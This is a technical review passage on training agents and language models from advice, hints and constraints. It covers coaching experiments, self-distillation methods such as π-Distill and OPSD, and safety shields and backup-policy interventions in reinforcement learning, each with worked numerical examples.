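To measure human effort, Watkins and colleagues asked researchers at the University of California, Berkeley to each spend 30 minutes coaching agents by clicking on the screen. A scripted coach had already taught these agents to follow advice. Policies that act without advice then learned from the agents' successful attempts.

In BabyAI, the agent had to fetch a key and open a locked door, a task it had never seen in training. People spent 30 minutes either coaching the agent or demonstrating the task with the arrow keys. Over three runs per condition, coaching had a slightly lower average success rate than demonstrations, and its results varied more. Waypoints had outperformed demonstrations in the scripted BabyAI tests, but that lead disappeared when both methods had the same amount of human time. The interface may be partly responsible, because several coaches found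 the clicking and scrolling hard to get used to, while the demonstrators already knew the arrow keys.

In Ant Maze, half an hour of coaching gave results comparable to those of an agent trained with programmed rewards and 3,000 more advice units, but there were only two runs per condition. Watkins and colleagues call the trials "suggestive not conclusive". The coaches were volunteers from the same university, and none of them did the grounding, which takes the most supervision before the agent can learn any new task. The trials give little evidence of how well a person without technical training could teach an agent from the beginning.

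### When the agent misreads advice

The most common failure in these experiments was poor grounding. About half of the BabyAI policies for high-level advice did badly on the test tasks, so Watkins and colleagues trained them further, using fewer than 4,000 samples from a policy that understood a simpler form of advice. They also report that the robot usually failed in one large Ant Maze even with the coach's help. They call this maze 13×13, but the largest in their Ant results is 7×10, so they may mean that one. The advice-free policy can't learn anything useful by copying failed attempts, which would explain the row of zeros.

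An agent can also learn to respond to its situation instead of the coach's advice. Suppose that during grounding, the coach says "open the door" whenever the agent faces a door. The agent can earn its full reward by opening every door it faces and ignoring the sentence. The mistake becomes visible only in a new task where the coach wants the agent to walk past a door. More varied training tasks would reduce the problem, because the same situation would then come with different advice.

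If an agent gets stuck, the coach can switch to a simpler form of advice, such as single moves instead of sentences. Switching uses more units, but it lets the coach handle tasks where none of the sub-goals the agent understands are suitable.

In most of the experiments, the scripted coaches made no mistakes. In a separate Point Maze test, Watkins and colleagues replaced some of the waypoints with random points in neighbouring squares, and heavy noise reduced performance significantly. They point out that a real teacher would probably notice that the agent wasn't making progress and correct the error, whereas the script left each wrong waypoint in place for as long as a right one. But a real teacher can also be wrong about the route itself and will then repeat the same mistake, which random noise does not test.

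The comparisons also depended on settings that Watkins and colleagues had to choose separately for each method, such as the form of advice, the amount of random variation in the demonstrations and the reward function. They tried to tune every method in good faith but say it is unclear what a fair comparison would be. In the revision, they thank a reader for finding a plotting error in an earlier version but don't say which plot was affected.

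### An attempt to extend the method

The safe-rl-team write-up tested a different way of moving an agent from one form of advice to another in Point Maze. The agent first trained on direction advice for 320 iterations, and the write-up then compared two ways of switching it to offset waypoints.

In the original method, a new policy starts from scratch and learns from the old one. In their version, the old policy stays in place, and a small network converts each offset waypoint into a direction before the policy receives it. The converter trained for about seven hours on randomly generated examples, which contained no walls, and ended with a mean squared error of about 2.5. This is rather inaccurate, since always guessing zero would give an error of 4.8 if the directions were spread evenly over their range of −3.8 to 3.8.

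| Iteration | Average reward, original method | Average reward, converter |
|---|---|---|
| 300, before the switch | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 320, at the switch | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 420 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| 520 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| 620 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 720 | 0.007 | 0.038 |

The agent with the converter kept more of its ability and recovered to almost half its earlier reward. The agent with the original method, bootstrapping, showed no clear progress in 400 iterations. The comparison is uneven because a technical problem stopped the bootstrapping run after 440 iterations, while the converter run lasted 900. The developers expect bootstrapping to do better eventually, because errors in the converter limit what its agent can achieve.

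This is weak evidence against the 2021 results. The write-up gives average reward, not success rates, and reports no repeated runs. It covers only the switch from one form of advice to another, not the training of a policy that needs no advice. It also uses direction advice to teach offset waypoints, whereas Watkins and colleagues started with offsets because agents learned them most easily.

The developers' complaint that pairs of numbers aren't "rich" advice applies to all the advice they tested, though only partly to BabyAI's scripted sentences. Those sentences followed a few templates, and some included coordinates, as in "Pick up the green key at [6, 3]". They were also no more effective on average than offset waypoints. In the human BabyAI trial, the coaches clicked on waypoints. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn from advice in several formats, but not whether it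 could learn from whatever a person chose to say.

A BabyAI waypoint, given as a pair of numbers, lasted 11 steps on average, so it replaced about 11 separate instructions. How long advice stays useful matters more for saving a coach's effort than whether the advice is a sentence.

### Learning more than the coach can teach

Coached agents stopped improving in some tasks that reward-only agents eventually mastered. In the 3×3 and 6×6 Ant Mazes, reward-only agents had a success rate of zero at the stage of training shown in the table, but they were almost perfect after a million advice units, while the coached agents had levelled off. Watkins and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when supervision is the main expense.

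The cloning objective explains the plateau. If the coached robot reaches its goal in only 60% of attempts, a policy that copies all of them has no signal for which ones to prefer. Copying only the successful attempts would help, but the policy would still not learn a way of walking that the coached robot never tried.

A natural remedy is to go on learning from reward. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, combine the two kinds of learning in a method called SAGE. The teacher is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and names the next action. The agent asks for help only when it is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its policy:

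H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The entropy is zero if the agent is sure of its action and highest if all actions are equally likely. When the entropy is above a fixed threshold, the agent carries out the teacher's suggestion and learns it by cloning. When it is below the threshold, the agent chooses its own action and learns from the reward. The teacher's suggestions need no grounding because they name actions the agent can carry out directly.

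In one task, the agent earned a reward only if it picked a card of the right suit five times in a row. The teacher acting alone scored 0, and an agent without a teacher scored 0.007 out of 1. The agent trained with SAGE consulted the teacher on 13.3% of training steps and scored 1.000 without help at test time. A teacher that is right 40% of the time gets five in a row in only about 1% of attempts, but those few successes give the agent a reward to learn from. Across the six main tasks, the agent consulted the teacher on between 1.2% and 13.3% of training steps.

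Cloning was essential. When the agent followed the teacher's suggestions without learning to imitate them, it failed completely in the card task, even with a perfect teacher. Bonetta and colleagues expected that giving more weight to suggestions that led to higher returns would help, but they found no consistent benefit.

A teacher can also make an agent perform worse. In a task that required crossing a strip of lava, an agent without a teacher scored 0.945, one taught by the vision-language model scored 0.688, and one whose teacher gave random suggestions scored 0. Each figure is the average of the best scores from three runs, so typical performance may have been lower.

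Whether reward-only learning catches up with coached learning depends on how often the agent is rewarded. In Ant Maze, the robot received a reward for every step in the right direction, so it could improve gradually without a coach. In one of Bonetta and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to cross a frozen lake and earned a reward only at the goal. After 5 million steps, the reward-only agent scored 0.003 because it almost never found the goal, while an agent with a perfect teacher scored 0.997.

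Copying also fails when the coach has information that the agent will never see, as with the lorry driver's flood report, however good the advice is. Watkins and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2021 experiments by making BabyAI fully observable and giving the maze agents a map, so the advice-free policy could in principle work out everything the coach knew about the route. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a further round of reinforcement learning after imitation as a common response to the problem.

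*RAIL* (2026) instead changes the teacher, which learns by reinforcement learning but may use only information that the student can also recover from its own observations. Under that rule, the lorry driver's coach could not use the flood report. The coach would learn to take the long road for a reward of 7, and the driver could copy that choice exactly.

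## Hints during training in language models

A language model generates each word based on the text before it, so a coach can advise it by adding a sentence to its prompt. Developers often leave such hints in permanently, which makes prompts longer and every request more expensive. Context distillation makes the hints unnecessary by training the model to behave without them as it would with them. In the CAMDP's notation, q(a|s,c) is the model with a hint c in its prompt, and π(a|s) is the model without it.

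*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025), *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) share this structure with the CAMDP, but none cites Watkins and colleagues. They build on earlier context distillation, imitation learning, and the 2009 idea of privileged information, which a learner has during training but not afterwards.

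### How a hint changes the next token

Suppose an online shop's support agent has a customer's email address and must choose what to do next. For simplicity, each option is a single token. The hint is "Find the customer's account from the email first".

| Next step | Without the hint | With the hint | Without the hint, after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the account | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
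| Open an order | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Ask a question | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The first two columns come from the same model with the same weights. The hinted version is the teacher q and the unhinted one is the student π. Training reduces the KL divergence between them,

KL(q‖π) = Σₐ q(a|s,c) log [ q(a|s,c) / π(a|s) ]

which is 0.84 here. Each update changes a token's score, the number from which the model computes its probability, in proportion to q − π. That is +0.60 for finding the account, −0.35 for opening an order and −0.25 for asking a question. One update of size 1 gives the last column, and further updates bring the student close to 0.80 with no hint in its prompt.

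Behavioural cloning would use only the action the teacher took. The KL loss uses all three probabilities, so the student also learns how likely the teacher was to take the other actions.

Some methods reverse the divergence to KL(π‖q), which mainly penalises the student for outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability. Methods also differ in whether the teacher or the student generates the training text. As in behavioural cloning, text generated by the teacher leaves out the student's own mistakes. In on-policy training, the student generates the text, so the teacher can evaluate every token of the student's attempt.

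### Hints written by people

Alakuijala and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to answer questions by writing code that calls tools such as database searches. They proceeded as follows:

1. People wrote tool instructions and advice for each type of task, and the model attempted the training tasks with the relevant hints in its prompt.
2. A student copy trained on these runs with most of the hints removed. It minimised KL(q‖π) at every token, in the reasoning as well as the code.
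3. The student then attempted the tasks alone. People described the kinds of mistake it made, and a language model searched the runs for the steps where each kind occurred.
4. The program inserted a corrective hint at each of those steps and sampled new actions from the hinted model. The student learned to produce them without the hint.

The last two steps ran twice, for three rounds of training. The teacher generated the data in the first round. In later rounds, the teacher supplied corrections for situations supplied by the student, much like the CAMDP variant in which the coach advises after an attempt. The loss contains no reward, although the researchers used known answers to find the failed runs.

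The table shows success rates on two benchmarks, ToolQA (questions about databases and documents) and OfficeBench (office tasks such as editing spreadsheets and calendars).

| Agent | Hints in the prompt | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | All tasks | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | All tasks | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Llama, untrained | Current task only | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama, round 1 | None | 91.8% | 82.8% |
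| Llama, round 2 | None | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Llama, round 3 | None | 97.9% | 90.3% |

The final agent did slightly better than its first teacher because the later hints corrected mistakes that the original ones had missed. It used about 5,600 input tokens per ToolQA task, compared with 75,000 for the untrained model with every hint in its prompt. Its lead over GPT-4o on OfficeBench is too small to mean much, since GPT-4o had only one trial. The ToolQA test questions used the same templates as the training questions. In a separate test with new templates, the agent scored just below GPT-4o.

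The corrections took 32 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. Alakuijala and colleagues estimate the human effort at about 8 hours for ToolQA and 10 for OfficeBench, but their estimate of 19 minutes per hint would give about 10 and 8, so the two totals may have been swapped. Neither total includes the time spent writing the initial hints, and the researchers did the work themselves.

They removed each section of the first-round hints from the student's prompt with probability 0.9, keeping the rest so that the model would not learn to ignore its prompt. The model scored 82.8% on OfficeBench after the first round, compared with 79.4% when they removed every hint. The difference is about one standard error.

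### Hints taken from a stronger model

Companies that sell access to advanced models often hide the models' reasoning, so a developer can see what a model did but not why. Penaloza and colleagues turned these actions into hints. They collected successful runs from DeepSeek V3.1 and gave the teacher either the full list of tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a summary that the model in training had written.

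A single network acts as both teacher and student, depending on whether the hint is in its prompt. In the first of their two methods, π-Distill, the teacher generates the runs. Training maximises w J_q + (1 − w) J_π, where w sets how much of the training goes to the teacher and

J_q = E_q[R] − β KL(q‖π)

J_π = E_q[ (π/q) R ] − β KL(q‖π)

R is the reward for a whole run. The first objective trains the model to succeed with the hint, while the penalty β discourages solutions that the student would be unlikely to produce. The second objective trains the student on the same runs, and the ratio π/q corrects for the teacher having generated them. Each objective holds the other policy fixed in the KL term, but the two policies share weights, so training one also changes the other.

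In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the student generates the runs and the objective is

J = E_π[R] − β KL(π‖q)

Both methods keep the task's reward in the objective, which makes them the closest of these language-model methods to a CAMDP.

The researchers tested them on Travel Planner, with 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks, and on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service. The τ-Bench agents trained only on retail tasks, so the airline tasks were new to them. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

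| Training | Travel Planner | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Imitation with DeepSeek's reasoning, then RL | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| OPSD | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, student only (w = 0) | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| π-Distill, both (w = 0.5) | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, teacher only (w = 1) | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

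All three versions of π-Distill beat imitation with full reasoning on the retail and travel tasks, although they had access only to DeepSeek's actions. DeepSeek scored 45.0% on Travel Planner, which the student nearly matched, and 51.3% on retail, where the student remained far behind. The airline results are too noisy to rank the methods because there are only 50 tasks and the standard deviations over three runs are as high as 6 points. Each score also comes from the best stretch of three consecutive checkpoints, which somewhat inflates every method's results. With a smaller 4-billion-parameter model, the student-only version was the only one to beat the imitation baseline on retail.

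The most detailed hint was not always the best. π-Distill generally did worse when a hint changed the model's behaviour a lot, because the student then had to change more to match it. OPSD usually did best with the full tool calls, but for Qwen3-8B on retail, those hints changed behaviour the most and gave the worst result. Hints can also be too weak. When Penaloza and colleagues gave only tool names as hints on τ-Bench and trained only the teacher, the teacher learned to ignore them and did worse than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

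### Hints drawn from feedback

A travel guide has no correct answer to check. Developers usually ask a language model to grade such writing against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and then train on the grade. Ye and colleagues use the same assessment to produce advice:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. A coach, either GPT-4o or a frozen copy of the original model, compares the answer with the rubric and writes general advice, such as to use more varied descriptions.
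3. A teacher, also a frozen copy of the original model, reads the prompt and the advice, and calculates its own probabilities for each next token along the student's answer.
4. The student reduces KL(π‖q), averaged over the tokens of its answer, without seeing the advice.

Unlike in a CAMDP, the coach and the rubric determine what the student should learn to do, because this loss contains no reward.

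Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B with advice on 7,500 requests from real users. The baseline was reinforcement learning on a score from 1 to 10, using the same rubrics and feedback models. Across two student models, two feedback models and five benchmarks, training with advice scored higher than the baseline in 18 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one. Some margins were small. Qwen, coached by a copy of itself, scored 80.0 on held-out requests, against 79.2 for the baseline. OLMo, coached the same way, gained more on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a win rate of 50.8% against 45.9%. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and graded every benchmark, so the results partly measure how well the students matched its preferences, though Ye and colleagues report similar trends with a stronger grader.

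The paper argues that advice helps because it carries more information than a score. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of text could carry 17,600. The paper acknowledges that the second figure is a capacity, so it is a poor guide to how much of the advice is useful. A better test limited the coach to choosing one of ten fixed instructions, which also carries at most 3.3 bits. A small Qwen model reached 66.3 with the fixed instructions, 67.7 with ordinary scores and 68.6 with free-text advice. The fixed instructions did worse than scores with the same capacity, so the number of bits alone doesn't explain the results.

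Using a model as the coach saves human time, but the model's advice may be poor. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, found that instructions written by people raised the success of two small agents in text-based games by 5 percentage points. Instructions that a model generated from the agents' past runs did not reliably beat a fixed prompt. The agents kept the instructions in view, so the experiment tested the quality of the hints, not how well a student learns from them. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) trains the coach on whether its advice leads to a correct second attempt at the same problem. After training on mathematics, the coach also gave better advice for text games and for following instructions.

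### Behaviour that depends on the hint

A student can learn to act as if it had information that only the teacher had. Suppose two customers open with the same request to return a lamp. In training, the teacher is given a hint to return order 33 for the first customer and order 58 for the second. Without a hint, the student should look up the orders, but it can learn to choose an order number without doing so.

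| Next step | Teacher, hint 33 | Teacher, hint 58 | Best student under KL(q‖π) | Best student under KL(π‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return order 33 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Return order 58 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Look up the orders | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

With KL(q‖π), the student does best by matching the average of the two teachers. It then names an order without checking 82% of the time, and half of those guesses are wrong. With KL(π‖q), it guesses less often because each guess is very unlikely under one of the teachers, but it still guesses 58% of the time.

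*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the smallest possible KL(q‖π) loss equals the mutual information between the hint and the teacher's action, given what the student can see. This measures how much the hint reveals about the action beyond the student's own view. Here it is 0.47, and more training can't bring the loss below that. The lorry driver who copied trips made with a flood report had the same problem.

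When hints harm a reasoning model, the model often becomes overconfident. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little reason to express doubt or try another approach, and a student that copies it may stop doing so too. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) summarises studies in which hinted teachers suppressed expressions of uncertainty and penalised words that students use when reconsidering an answer. Giving teachers full solutions did more damage than giving them only final answers. A critical review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), describes relative performance losses of up to 17% for reasoning models, although the same information helped models trained only to follow instructions.

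Hints can also affect style. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that teacher and student disagreed strongly on words such as "hint", and that runs containing such words became more common during training. Penalizing these words did not noticeably change task performance. The effect was more harmful when Ye and colleagues gave their teacher the coach's full critique instead of general advice. The student began to imitate a critic, and its accuracy on a separate instruction-following test fell from 68.0% to 64.6%, whereas with general advice it was 68.8%.

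The content of a hint may not be the only reason a model gets worse. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared full solutions, final answers and solutions to unrelated problems as hints across five models. One reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse with every type of hint.

An improvement also does not prove that the student learned from the hint. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3 models on science and mathematics and found no consistent benefit from giving the teacher the correct solution. The students' predictions moved more towards the original model's own reasoning style than towards what the solution added. Solutions clearly help the teacher, so the difficulty is in passing that benefit to the student. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a small model continuing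 from failed attempts reached the right answer 77% of the time when given the solution, 37% without it and 32% when given an unrelated solution.

### Making hints easier to absorb

The simplest remedy is to give hints that apply whenever the student sees the same situation. For example, "Look up the customer's orders first" works for both lamp customers, so the two teachers would agree and the student could match them. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) notes related work in which structured guidance did better than full solutions.

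Training can also keep the teacher's outputs close to what the student can produce. In 17 of 21 configurations, Penaloza and colleagues got their best results with a KL penalty above zero, and their most reliable choice was to train the teacher and student together. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student reads a critique and rewrites its answer from the last error onwards. It then trains on the rewrite without seeing the critique, so the examples at least show corrections in its own words.

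Other methods limit where the hint has an effect. *AdviSD* (2026), which trains a model to advise other models, applies the distillation loss only to selected decisions but learns from reward on every episode. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) caps each possible token's contribution to the loss at 0.05 so that no token dominates. The cap can also block useful corrections. In the first shop example, "find the account" contributes 1.11, so it would have no direct effect on the update until the student gave it a probability of about 75%.

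### How much grounding a language model needs

These three language-model methods have no separate grounding phase like the one in the CAMDP experiments, because the models can already read instructions. When Alakuijala and colleagues had a model rephrase all their first-round ToolQA hints, the success rate was 91.9%, compared with 91.8% for the original wording. Watkins and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had trouble even when they received the same waypoint in different coordinates.

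However, a model that can read a hint may not be able to use it. Penaloza and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which failed every task even with hints, so they had to train it on DeepSeek's full runs first. On Travel Planner, Qwen3-8B initially did worse with its own summaries than with no hint, but the summaries became useful once the teacher had trained with them. π-Distill therefore includes some grounding whenever it trains the teacher, but this happens at the same time as distillation and on the same tasks. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that, with written feedback, ordinary distillation can leave much of the guidance unused while passing on unrelated preferences of the teacher.

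## Combining advice with constraints

A coach's warning and a constraint can rule out the same action, but mistakes in them have different consequences. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an incorrect constraint can eliminate the best policy, whereas advice is only a recommendation and may be poor or incomplete. Suppose the delivery robot is told to keep out of the workshop, and the workshop is harmless. A constraint would reduce the robot's discounted reward by 2.7 per delivery for as long as it stands, while with advice the robot loses only the time it takes to learn that the workshop is safe. If the workshop is dangerous, however, a robot that has only advice may enter it to find out, which a constraint would prevent.

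### Advice that only changes the order of exploration

Toro Icarte and colleagues write advice in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "always avoid nails" or "get the key, then go to the door". A program turns each statement into finite automata, which track the part of the advice that comes next, much as automata track history-dependent rules in a CMDP. If the agent steps on a nail, the automaton returns to its previous state, so the advice to avoid nails still applies.

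The agent learns with a version of R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and assumes that every untried action earns the highest possible reward. In ordinary R-MAX, the agent heads for the nearest untried action. In the new version, it prefers untried actions that seem to bring it closer to the next step in the advice, and it leaves actions that the advice warns against until last. The agent needs some prior knowledge to judge closeness, which in the grid worlds was the distance to each object, ignoring walls.

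The agent eventually tries every action it can reach, so it learns an optimal policy if the environment is deterministic, and a near-optimal one otherwise, however bad the advice is. But the method can't guarantee safety, because an agent told to avoid a hole will still step into it once it has nothing else left to try.

Good advice helped a lot when training time was limited. On ten random maps, each with four rooms, falling into a hole carried a penalty of 1,000 and ended the episode. In a typical run without advice, the agent had not reached the last door after 50,000 steps. Advice to fetch keys and go to doors wasn't enough, because the agent always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid nails and holes worked much better, and the two together worked best. In a simpler room with one key and one door, however, agents told to fetch the key soon found a policy that followed the advice,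 but they took longer than ordinary R-MAX to find the optimal policy.

### Shields

If an agent must not take an unsafe action even once, a shield between the policy and the environment can block or replace the action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pre-shielding, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, from post-shielding, which checks the chosen action and corrects it if necessary. If the shield enforces a coach's instruction, such as "keep out of the workshop", the instruction constrains the agent even if the agent has not learned what the words mean.

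Most shields rely on prior knowledge of the environment or of what counts as unsafe. Bethell and colleagues designed one that learns from experience instead. They call it ADVICE, but the name is an acronym and no teacher is involved. It works in four steps:

1. The agent trains without protection for 500 to 1,000 episodes. The program labels an action unsafe if it led directly to a failure, and safe if it reached a goal or was the first action of an episode.
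2. A neural network learns a representation in which safe examples lie close together and far from unsafe ones.
3. When the agent proposes a new action, the shield finds the most similar recorded examples and rejects the action if too few of them are safe.
4. The shield then tests a range of other actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value among those that pass. If none passes, the original action goes ahead.

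The shield also becomes stricter or more lenient depending on how many failures the agent has had recently. Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer safety violations than leading alternatives, with competitive reward.

The agent still has no protection in the early episodes. An earlier shield of this kind needed about 10,000 episodes to become useful, so 1,000 is an improvement, but that is too many if a failure injures someone. Another weakness is that only the last action before a failure is labelled unsafe. If a car brakes too late, the recorded example comes from the moment before the crash, when it may be too late for any other action to help.

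### Intervening with a backup policy

A shield can also leave the agent dependent on it. If the shield corrects every move towards the workshop and the robot receives no penalty, the robot has no incentive to stop proposing such moves, and it may enter the workshop once the shield is gone.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, address this with the SAILR method. They give the agent a cost of 1 the first time it enters an unsafe state, from which it cannot return, so the expected discounted cost is a discounted probability of failure. They also assume the designer has a backup policy μ that is fairly safe from the starting state but need not perform the task well.

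Before each action, the program estimates how much the action would raise the risk of failure if the backup policy took over afterwards:

A_g(s,a) = Q_g(s,a) − Q_g(s,μ)

Here Q_g(s,a) is the estimated risk after taking action a, and Q_g(s,μ) is the risk if the backup policy acts straight away. If the difference is above a threshold, the backup policy takes control. Suppose the backup policy has a 1% risk of failure from the current state, the proposed action would raise this to 6%, and the threshold is 2 percentage points. The difference is 5 points, so the backup policy takes control. In a state where the backup policy itself has a 30% risk, an action with a 31% risk would be allowed, because the backup policy is only 1 point safer.

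From the learner's point of view, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. The learner faces an ordinary MDP in which needing rescue is bad, so any standard algorithm can train it. For the learned policy π̂ and any comparison policy π*, Wagener and colleagues prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

J_g(π̂) ≤ J_g(μ) + ε

where P is the probability that π* would trigger an intervention, and ε is how far π̂ falls short of the best return in the learner's own MDP. Both bounds apply to π̂ acting alone, after training has ended and the backup policy has gone.

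Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the return can be as high as 100, and P = 1% adds at most 2 to the loss. The safety bound is harder to make useful, because J_g cannot exceed 1. A policy that falls short of the best return by just 1% of the maximum has ε = 1, and the bound then allows it to fail with probability 1. To guarantee a risk within one percentage point of the backup policy's, the learner would have to come within 0.01 of the best return.

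This is a worst case, and the experiments were more encouraging. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues report that SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as standard safe-learning methods. It also found policies that performed well and could act safely without the backup.

### Advice inside a search

Advice can also restrict an agent's planning. Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead from the current state by simulating many possible futures and building a tree of the promising ones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) adds rules written in formal logic at two points in this search. Selection advice prunes branches of the tree that break a rule. Sampling advice restricts the random continuations used to estimate what lies beyond the tree. A ready-made shield can serve as selection advice.

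They tested the method on the game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pills while avoiding ghosts. Even the smaller of their two grids has about 10¹⁶ reachable states, too many for exact methods. With advice to avoid ghosts, the search matched or outperformed human players, while ordinary tree search did much worse. The search continues without the advice when no branch satisfies it, which can happen when several ghosts trap Pac-Man from both sides.

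### When pruning preserves the best value

Pruning by a shield or a search rule can remove the action the agent needs. In an ordinary MDP, pruning leaves the optimal value V* unchanged in every state exactly when each state keeps at least one action that attains the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation. If a state loses all such actions, its optimal value falls. Banning Sam from partying when sick doesn't lower Sam's optimal value, but banning it when healthy lowers the value of starting healthy from 35.71 to 32.81.

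The person who decides what to prune rarely knows the exact values. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, show how much error is tolerable. Suppose a person's estimate Q_H(s,a) is always within β of the true optimal value Q*(s,a). The rule is to keep an action only if

Q_H(s,a) ≥ maxₐ′ Q_H(s,a′) − 2β

At worst, the estimate for the best action is β too low and the estimate for another action is β too high, so the best action can appear at most 2β worse. The rule therefore never removes an optimal action. By the same reasoning, any action it keeps is at most 4β worse than the best.

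Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time. An agent that makes a mistake of that size at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ) in total, which is five times the stated limit when γ is 0.8.

The person enforces the rule by blocking a pruned action, leaving the agent where it was and giving it a large negative reward. In one grid world, an agent that tries to walk into lava stays in its square and receives a reward of −200 or lower. It learns to avoid the lava without touching it, though it gets no signal that a person intervened.

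Constraints make the condition stricter. Suppose somebody knows the rewards of the lorry driver's two roads to within β = 1. Their estimates for the fast and safe roads differ by at least 4, which is more than 2β, so the rule removes the safe road and leaves the driver with no feasible policy. Removing the fast road instead would keep the driver within the limit of 0.25 but lower the best return from 5.5 to 4. The best policy needs both roads, so pruning in a CMDP has to keep all the actions used by at least one optimal feasible policy. A shield that bans the fast road is safe but cannot produce the optimal policy. It would have to allow the fast road on a quarter of trips, either at random or by keeping count.

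### Hedging among doubtful rules

An expert may believe that a rule would help but be unsure how to specify it. For example, people tend to like variety in recommendations, but a rule for variety could require three categories in the last five items or two in the last ten. In *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021) let the expert write several versions of the rule and the algorithm choose among them. Each version lists the actions allowed in each state.

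1. The program creates one learner for each rule, and it can include another learner with no rule at all.
2. Before each episode, it chooses the learner with the highest score, which is the learner's average return so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time the learner is used.
3. All the learners can use the data from that episode.
4. The program drops the learner it has just used if that learner's estimates have stopped changing, another learner has a higher average return, and a less restricted learner remains that allows everything the dropped one did.

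The bonus gives new learners a chance to run. A learner with an average return of 5 and a bonus of 2 runs before one with an average of 6 and a bonus of 0.3. The last condition in step 4 means that dropping a learner never rules out a policy, because some remaining learner could still find it.

Mu and colleagues prove that at least one learner whose rule allows the best policy will eventually be used more often than any learner whose rule excludes it. The proof assumes that every learner converges and that those whose rules allow the best policy find it. In simulators of film recommendation, tutoring and HIV treatment, and in a lunar landing game, their method found a good policy faster than the alternatives they tested.

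This kind of hedging suits rules meant to speed up learning, but it would be dangerous for safety limits. Suppose one of the driver's learners has the rule "never take the fast road" and another has no rule. The learner with the rule settles at an average return of 4 and the other at 10, so the program drops the safe learner. The program compares only reward, but the rule exists because of something the reward leaves out. Mu and colleagues sometimes call their rules "restrictions" to distinguish them from the constraints of safe reinforcement learning.

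### Limiting the advice itself

Advice takes somebody's time. The CAMDP puts no limit on it, but a CMDP can, by treating each request for advice as a cost.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, do this for advice that continues after training. In their example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The right choice depends on the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth. An automated agent knows exactly how the treatment works but, for privacy reasons, sees only the hormone level. The physician sees all three but always makes the worse choice.

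| Who decides | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 4,649 |
| Random choice | 12,147 |
| Agent without advice | 12,162 |
| Agent, advice up to 10% of the time | 13,023 |
| Agent, advice up to 50% of the time | 15,580 |
| Agent, advice up to 90% of the time | 18,736 |
| Agent, advice always | 19,650 |

The agent with advice does best by doing the opposite of what the physician intends. The physician's decision reveals information about mood and wealth that the agent can't observe, so advice can be valuable even if the adviser performs worse than chance. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that advice doesn't improve the best possible performance if it depends only on what the agent can observe, as it did in Watkins and colleagues' experiments.

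To add the budget, Zhang and Bareinboim make the physician's intended decision part of the state and let the agent choose at each step whether to use the advice. The budget is then a constraint on the occupancy measure that limits the discounted share of time in which the agent uses advice to at most δ. Two further conditions prevent the agent from using advice without counting it against the budget. Its decision to ask must not depend on what the physician would have said, and neither may its treatment when it doesn't use the advice. They write these conditions as nonlinear constraints, which linear programming can't handle, so they use polynomial optimisation.

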